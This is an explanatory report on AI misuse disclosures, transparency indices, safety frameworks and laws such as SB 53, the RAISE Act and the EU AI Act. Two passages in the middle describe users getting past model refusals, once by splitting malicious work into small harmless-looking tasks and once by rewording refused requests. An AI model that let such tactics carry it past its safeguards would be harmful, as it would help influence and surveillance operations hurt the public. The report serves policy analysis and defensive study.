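Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI disrupted that it rated Category 5. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, links the high rating to fact-checks and official denials. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz, which the government publicly denied. In Ecuador, fact-checkers investigated a false video claiming the government was recruiting citizens to fight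 for Ukraine.

These public reactions are better evidence than the operators' own claims of success, which come from reports they wrote to their superiors and had reason to exaggerate. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI investigated the claimed impact itself. Still, an official denial shows only that a government thought a rumour worth answering, not how many people believed it.

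The rating also applies to the whole operation, so it is a poor measure of how much harm AI caused. OpenAI found that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Someone who saw only the number 5 could easily conclude that ChatGPT was central to the campaign, when the operators used it mostly for office work.

Ratings by different companies may not be comparable either. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. OpenAI's description of Category 3 requires some sign of spread to real audiences, so OpenAI might have put the same operation in Category 2.

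### Reports from other companies

Google and Microsoft have security teams that track hackers across the internet, so their reports cover more than misuse of their own models. In January 2025, Google described how state-backed groups were using its Gemini models. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method for stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later found that a Russian espionage group had used Claude in operations that involved the same method, and cited Microsoft's findings alongside its own.

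Meta releases open-weight models, but its threat reports are about its social networks. In August it removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts linked to an Iran-based operation that used AI to post about American politics, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Meta could report on these accounts because it runs Facebook and Instagram, but it can't monitor how people use its downloaded models in the same way.

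Much less is public about the misuse of specialised image and voice tools, which leaves gaps even in well-documented cases. Anthropic could not see what happened to the Bangladeshi operator's 1,500 image instructions, which were probably meant for another company's model because Claude couldn't generate images. OpenAI found scripts for Dark Clark's fake recordings, but a voice company might be better able to find out how someone produced the audio.

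### Selected cases and private evidence

Anthropic warns that the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse." They show that certain kinds of misuse are possible, but not how common those kinds are. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many cases it investigated but left out. OpenAI's count of 61 operations could rise because misuse is increasing or because its investigators have better tools. Anthropic's ban totals don't provide a useful comparison because they combine many kinds of violation.

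Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis gives a broader picture than a few selected cases, but it includes only people Anthropic caught, so it is likely to miss the most careful attackers.

It is also hard to tell why Fable and Mythos barely appear in the September report. Anthropic credits its safeguards, which may well have helped. But Fable was available to the public for only a little over two months of the reporting period, and Mythos was available only to approved users. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

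Outsiders can verify only part of Anthropic's report. They can't read the conversations or inspect the account data that link a user to a government, and The National (2026) quoted one user on X who complained after the report's publication that its claims "cannot be verified". But Anthropic publishes web addresses and social media accounts that other investigators can examine, and some of its findings match earlier work. For example, Anthropic connected one surveillance platform to a company called S2T, whose products the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023 from a leaked brochure.

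Developers also publish because reports about stopped attacks make them look vigilant, and some cases support their commercial or political goals. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, which OpenAI wants to build. CyberScoop noted that the company was "not a neutral party". OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda had caused Americans' opposition, and it gave the two campaigns low ratings of 1 and 2. Even so, a headline about Chinese interference could make genuine local complaints seem suspicious.

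According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic lists distillation alongside biological misuse and weapons in its report, and accuses the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. The accusation may be true, but Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in making it, which is a good reason to want outside evidence.

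The reports are more convincing when they include failures, which a company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to publish. Anthropic admitted that Claude had helped one Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but its safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

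### What defenders and policymakers can use

Other companies can act on a threat report even if they can't check all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits a report by Anthropic with helping OpenAI link an operation on Claude to the actor behind one it had stopped on ChatGPT the year before. Without that report, each company might have attributed its case to a separate group. Exposure can also damage an operation directly. A fake think tank, for example, is much less useful once editors know who runs it.

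Some findings lead to new safeguards. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives, and is using the surveillance cases to train its models.

Anthropic's findings on influence operations also led to a change in policy. The company found a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts for manipulating Malaysian politics and linked it to a company in Istanbul that sold access to it. Claude refused some of the work, but the operators reworded their requests and kept building. Four weeks after publishing the case, Anthropic announced its policy section on deceptive campaigns, which explicitly bans selling such tools.

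## How smaller developers compare with the largest labs

Few developers publish as much about misuse as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations disclosed about the effects of their models. It found that a leading group had made "moderate" progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest only "limited" progress. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are.

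Developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vary in size and focus. Meta and Alibaba are huge companies that can fund their AI work from other businesses. Midjourney and ElevenLabs are specialised startups, and Mistral and Cohere sell general-purpose language models, mainly to businesses.

### Six points of comparison

Two independent assessments cover many of these companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 companies disclosed about the models that were their flagships in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table combines their findings with the developers' own policies and reports.

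"No credit" means that Wan and colleagues looked for the information and did not find enough to award a point. "Unclear" means that the published scores don't provide a definite answer, and "not assessed" means that neither index covered the company.

| Developer | Usage policy | Complaints and flaw reports | Risk results published at release | Safety framework with thresholds | Outside testing | Enforcement figures |
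|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, November 2026 | User reports and appeals | Yes, September 2026 | Yes, April 2025, under revision | Yes, named assessors, 2026 | Partial, first half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes, November 2026 | Feedback button and email | Yes, November 2026 | Yes, July 2026 | Yes, METR and others, 2026 | Yes, first half of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, December 2024 | Feedback button and reward programme | No credit, 2025 | Yes, April 2026 | US government tests, 2026 | Unclear |
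| Meta | Yes, 2025 | Reward programme, 2026 | No credit, 2025 | Yes, 2026 | No named contractor, 2025 | No credit, 2025 |
| xAI | Yes, 2025 | No credit, 2025 | No credit, 2025 | Yes, 2026 | No named contractor, 2025 | Unclear |
| Mistral | Yes, 2025 | Unclear | No credit, 2025 | No full framework, 2026 | No named contractor, 2025 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Yes, 2025 | No credit, 2025 | No credit, 2025 | No, 2026 | No named contractor, 2025 | Unclear |
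| Alibaba | Yes, 2025 | No credit, 2025 | No credit, 2025 | No, 2026 | No named contractor, 2025 | Unclear |
| Midjourney | Yes, 2026 | No credit, 2025 | No credit, 2025 | No thresholds, 2025 | No named contractor, 2025 | Unclear |
| ElevenLabs | Yes, October 2026 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Character.AI | Yes, undated | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

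All 11 developers tell users what they may not do. A usage policy takes little effort to write and protects the company in a dispute, and a developer can borrow the wording from a competitor. The other five points require staff, outside partners or a willingness to publish bad news, and most of the smaller developers fall behind on them.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI got neither the point for user feedback nor the point for reporting model flaws. To get the feedback point, a company had to offer a way to send feedback and also publish a summary of what people complained about, so a company that missed it may still have a complaint button. The other point required a clear process for outsiders to report flaws in a model.

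The 2025 entries are also getting old. For example, Wan and colleagues assessed xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and both companies have released newer models since. New laws require some of these developers to publish more than they did then.

Several specialised companies are missing from both indices. Stability AI did not respond when Wan and colleagues contacted it, and Cohere declined to take part. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues scored only one image company, Midjourney, and no company that mainly makes synthetic voices or companion chatbots.

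### Who the laws cover

California, New York and the EU have passed laws requiring some practices that the largest labs had adopted voluntarily. These laws apply mainly to developers that train very large models.

| Law | Who it covers | Who has extra duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 1, 2026 |
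| New York's RAISE Act | The same computing threshold | The same revenue threshold | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such a model in the EU, whatever their revenue | Those whose model poses "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | In force since August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on marking AI content | Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Deployers that publish deepfakes and some other content | In force since August 2, 2026 |

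Outsiders usually can't check whether a company is above a computing threshold. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used in their final training run. Revenue is easier to establish. Both American laws count affiliated companies' revenue, so an AI lab inside a large group can't avoid the extra duties by having few sales of its own.

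Most image and voice startups probably fall outside the American laws. The laws cover only models designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which hardly describes a voice-cloning program. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large model also seems to be exempt, because the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the computing power needed to train such a model.

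### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the report to include the model's intended uses, a way for people to contact the developer, and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use. The law doesn't specify which uses developers must forbid.

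Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework, and their transparency reports must summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), they must summarise for the state the risks of using their models internally, and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Members of the public can also report serious incidents to the state. But the state's public-records law does not give anyone a right to see the incident reports or risk summaries, so regulators may learn things that users do not.

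An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how well they do so. A developer could run weak tests and still comply, as long as it described them accurately. It may also redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires it to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

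New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million.

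The amended bill (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. From 2028, the state will publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The public could get some idea from these reports of how often such incidents happen, which it can't get from developers' own reports on selected cases.

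Both states define a catastrophic risk similarly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. A company can therefore comply without publishing anything about fake nudes, voice fraud or suicidal users.

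### The EU's rules and the relief for open models

The EU's rules cover many more developers than California's. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. This threshold is a thousandth of California's and low enough to include some models from smaller companies.

The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and give information to businesses that build on the model. Both sets of documents must include the model's acceptable use policy. A deployer in Europe should therefore be able to get the rules from the developer, even if a cloud company sold it the model. But the developer doesn't have to publish these documents. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public disclosure apart from a summary of the model's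 training data.

Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

Open-source models are exempt because people who can inspect a model need less paperwork from its developer. But the exemption also removes the requirement for a written usage policy from the models that developers can supervise least. A company that releases a smaller model under the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't have to document any usage rules, while one whose licence makes the largest businesses ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence did, generally doesn't qualify for the exemption and has to document its policy.

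The EU AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The signatories listed by the European Commission include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as the smaller developers Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs, a German image company. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI, Runway, ElevenLabs and Character.AI are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act if it applies to them, but they have to show their compliance in another way.

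The code may also explain part of Mistral's poor results in the table, because a signatory must give its safety framework to the AI Office but can keep much of the text private. The lack of a full public framework is good evidence that Mistral tells the public little, but weaker evidence that it has no internal process.

### How the two indices score companies

Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they built their models, the models themselves and what happened after release, giving a point for each adequate disclosure. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

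Five of the questions concern usage policies. They cover whether the company says who may use the model, what users may do with it, how and how often it enforces its rules, and whether the rules differ between regions. Seven cover monitoring after release, including rewards for finding flaws, legal protection for researchers, and procedures for reporting misuse.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, relied more on judgement. It gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts graded companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale up to 4.3.

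| Company | Transparency score (out of 100) | Usage-policy points (out of 5) | Monitoring points (out of 7) | Safety Index grade and score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 5 | 4 | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 3 | C (2.01) | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 5 | C (2.28) | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 3 | 0 | F (0.47) | F |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | 2 | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Alibaba | 26 | 3 | 0 | D- (0.87) | D- |
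| Mistral | 18 | 3 | 3 | F (0.33) | F |
| xAI | 14 | 3 | 0 | F (0.65) | D |
| Midjourney | 14 | 3 | 0 | Not graded | Not graded |

Wan and colleagues give conflicting totals for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the ones that fit their published average.

All 13 companies got the first two usage-policy points, for stating who may use the model and for what. Only Anthropic got all five. Meta got just the first two, so it disclosed neither how it enforced its rules nor how often. OpenAI and five other companies in the table each got one more point, but the combined scores don't show what that point was for.

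The three highest scorers, all missing from the table, were IBM (95, the best result in the index's three years), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google, so a small budget doesn't explain Midjourney's score of 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the legal risk and can demand answers before it signs a contract, while someone making pictures for fun rarely asks how the company enforces its rules. Companies that prepared their own reports also tended to score higher, so the scores partly reflect that effort as well as the companies' usual openness.

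The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse. But they replaced or rewrote all but nine of the questions and made several harder, so much of the fall could come from the new test. There is better evidence that some companies have become less transparent. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its computing power and energy use. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

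The Safety Index shows a clear gap between the top three labs and the rest, but its best overall grade is a C+. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. It also found that the published frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. A smaller company that copied one of these frameworks would also copy its faults.

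### What disclosure scores leave out

A transparency score measures what a company publishes, not whether its policy is sensible or its enforcement works. In the 2025 index, xAI got as many usage-policy points as OpenAI. Wan and colleagues published those scores in December 2025, the same month that Grok's image editor began undressing strangers in pictures when users asked, despite xAI's rules.

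Ban totals have a similar problem. A company could earn a point for publishing how many accounts it closes even if half of those users had done nothing wrong. Another company might prevent most abuse through careful product design, ban few people and get no credit because it publishes no figures.

The Safety Index tries to measure more than disclosure by including results from standard safety tests, a company's record of serious incidents and its military work. The institute still depends on public information and can't verify most of what companies report. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey, so some of their low grades may be due to good practices they didn't report. The experts also had to judge Chinese companies that deal with their regulators mostly in private, although the institute gave them background on Chinese law.

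Some of its choices are political as well as technical. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. People who oppose such a ban could reasonably reject that measure of safety. But this indicator is only one of 37 and can't explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and Mistral.

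Both indices are most useful for finding specific gaps. A user or regulator who sees Midjourney's zero for monitoring knows what to ask the company about next, but can learn almost nothing from the difference between DeepSeek's 32 and Meta's 31.

### Do developers of weaker models need a framework?

Smaller developers can argue that safety frameworks make sense only for the most capable models. The thresholds in these frameworks concern rare and extreme abilities, and the largest labs will usually reach them first. Testing is also expensive. A proper trial of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon may need laboratories, specialists and dozens of volunteers, which would be a waste of money for a company whose models only generate voices.

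The laws in California and New York largely reflect this argument, and it fits some of the companies in the Safety Index. When the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade in April 2026, none of DeepSeek's models was among the ten most capable on the public ranking the institute used. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index because of its continuing research.

A biological weapon is just as dangerous whether the model that helped make it is the best in the world or the twentieth best. The largest labs set most of their biology thresholds at a fixed level of ability, so a company that is a year behind may reach them a year later. Anthropic expected competitors to catch up with its restricted Mythos models within a year. A smaller developer that waits until then to write a framework will have to work out its tests and safeguards when it already has a dangerous model.

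A threshold based on computing power can miss a smaller developer with a highly capable model. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. In two years, a developer could match the capability of a model at today's threshold using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it. When the legislature passed SB 53, it found that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need new legislation.

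DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral all publish open weights. They can't withdraw a model after posting it, so they have more reason to test it beforehand, even if it is somewhat weaker.

A developer also needs some evidence that its model is weaker. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs had tested their flagship model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. The others may have been right that their models were safe, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' own assurances.

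A full framework with a large testing staff would be excessive for most small developers. A small developer of general-purpose models could instead publish a short document that names the dangerous abilities it checks for, the public tests it runs, and the result that would make it stop and get outside help. Before each release, it could compare the new model with ones that specialists have already examined. If the model did no better on biology and hacking tests than an older open model, a few pages might be enough. The tests could miss an unusual ability, but running them is much better than assuming the model is safe.

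The argument that a developer's models are too weak to be dangerous is reasonable for Midjourney and ElevenLabs when the concern is weapons or hacking. It is unconvincing for Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models write code and answer scientific questions. It doesn't apply to xAI or Meta, which compete with the largest labs and have published frameworks.

### Harms that the frameworks hardly cover

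Image, voice and companion products rarely threaten the kind of disaster that safety frameworks describe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would not come close to covering Grok's sexualised images, the suicide of one teenager after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, or a wave of phone scams that used cloned voices.

These harms reach many people one at a time, so a framework designed to catch a single catastrophic event can miss them even when the total harm is very large. They also depend less on how capable the model is. A better model might make a more realistic fake, but an older image editor can still humiliate someone, and a companion chatbot that knows little biology can encourage a lonely child to depend on it.

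Google DeepMind's framework is a partial exception because it now covers harmful manipulation, a change that Wan and colleagues link to the EU's Code of Practice. This category could include a chatbot that systematically changes people's beliefs or behaviour in dangerous ways. But the threshold is meant for harm on a severe scale, so it would probably not have stopped the release of an ordinary companion app.

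The largest labs address these harms in other ways. Their usage policies ban non-consensual intimate images, their staff report child sexual abuse, and OpenAI held back both voice cloning and erotica even though no threshold required it to. But their frameworks don't cover these harms, and the labs have made no comparable public promise about when such a harm would stop a launch. Their record is also seriously flawed. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have sued OpenAI and Google as well, claiming that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves.

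Even the Safety Index covers these harms poorly. It added an indicator for major incidents this year, but it acknowledges that its section on current harms relies heavily on standard tests and probably understates the real damage. That damage includes deaths, psychosis linked to chatbots, and loss of independent thinking, which are hard to count and hard to trace to one company.

Specialised companies would gain little by copying OpenAI's framework, but they could apply its method to their own risks. A companion-chatbot company could have testers pose as 14-year-olds for several weeks and promise not to launch a new model if it starts a sexual conversation or discourages them from seeking help. A voice company could test whether someone can clone a politician's voice from recorded speeches, and withhold the feature until the attempts fail. An image company could do the same with photographs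 of strangers. These tests cost less than a trial involving biological weapons, and they address harms that have already occurred.

Such thresholds would be harder to set for slower harms. Nobody can say exactly how many hours a day with a chatbot is too many, and some people may benefit from long conversations. A company could still decide in advance which signs of dependence it will track and who has the power to change the product if those signs get worse.

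### Child-safety commitments and content marks

Some smaller developers have joined agreements aimed at particular harms. In April 2024, the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human announced principles for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Stability AI, Mistral and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, signed up alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Midjourney was not among the original signatories.

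Under the principles, companies agreed to keep abuse material out of their training data, test their models for the ability to produce it, and keep looking for misuse after release. These commitments are more relevant to an image company than most of a large lab's safety framework. Excluding the material from training also helps with open models, because the developer can do it while still in control of the model, and a model that never learned from such images should be harder to misuse later. But the commitments are voluntary, and outsiders have trouble checking the most important one, the exclusion of abuse material from training data, because few companies let anyone examine that data.

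Many developers have agreed to mark what their models generate. They can attach a signed record of which tool made a file, or hide a signal in the picture or sound. The record holds more information but is missing from a screenshot. A hidden signal can survive copying and compression better, though a determined person may be able to remove it.

Marking AI-generated content is now a legal duty in the EU. The European Commission has a voluntary code to help companies comply, and about half of its signatories are small or recently founded. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral and the video company Synthesia among the signatories, together with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Smaller developers have signed the code far more readily than they have published safety frameworks. Marking content is a defined technical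 task, it applies to nearly every company that makes images or audio, and one supplier's tool can serve many of them.

Marks that identify content as AI-generated help newspapers check suspicious photographs and platforms label fake recordings, but they help the person depicted much less. A woman whose classmates share a fake nude of her is humiliated even if it is correctly labelled as AI-generated. People who run an open image model at home can also turn the marking off, and criminals have a strong reason to do so.

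ElevenLabs requires a speaker to read a text aloud before it makes a professional voice clone. This consent check prevents some impersonation, which neither a mark nor a biology threshold could do. The company's quicker cloning service, however, relied on the user's word. No index scores companies on how strong their consent checks are.
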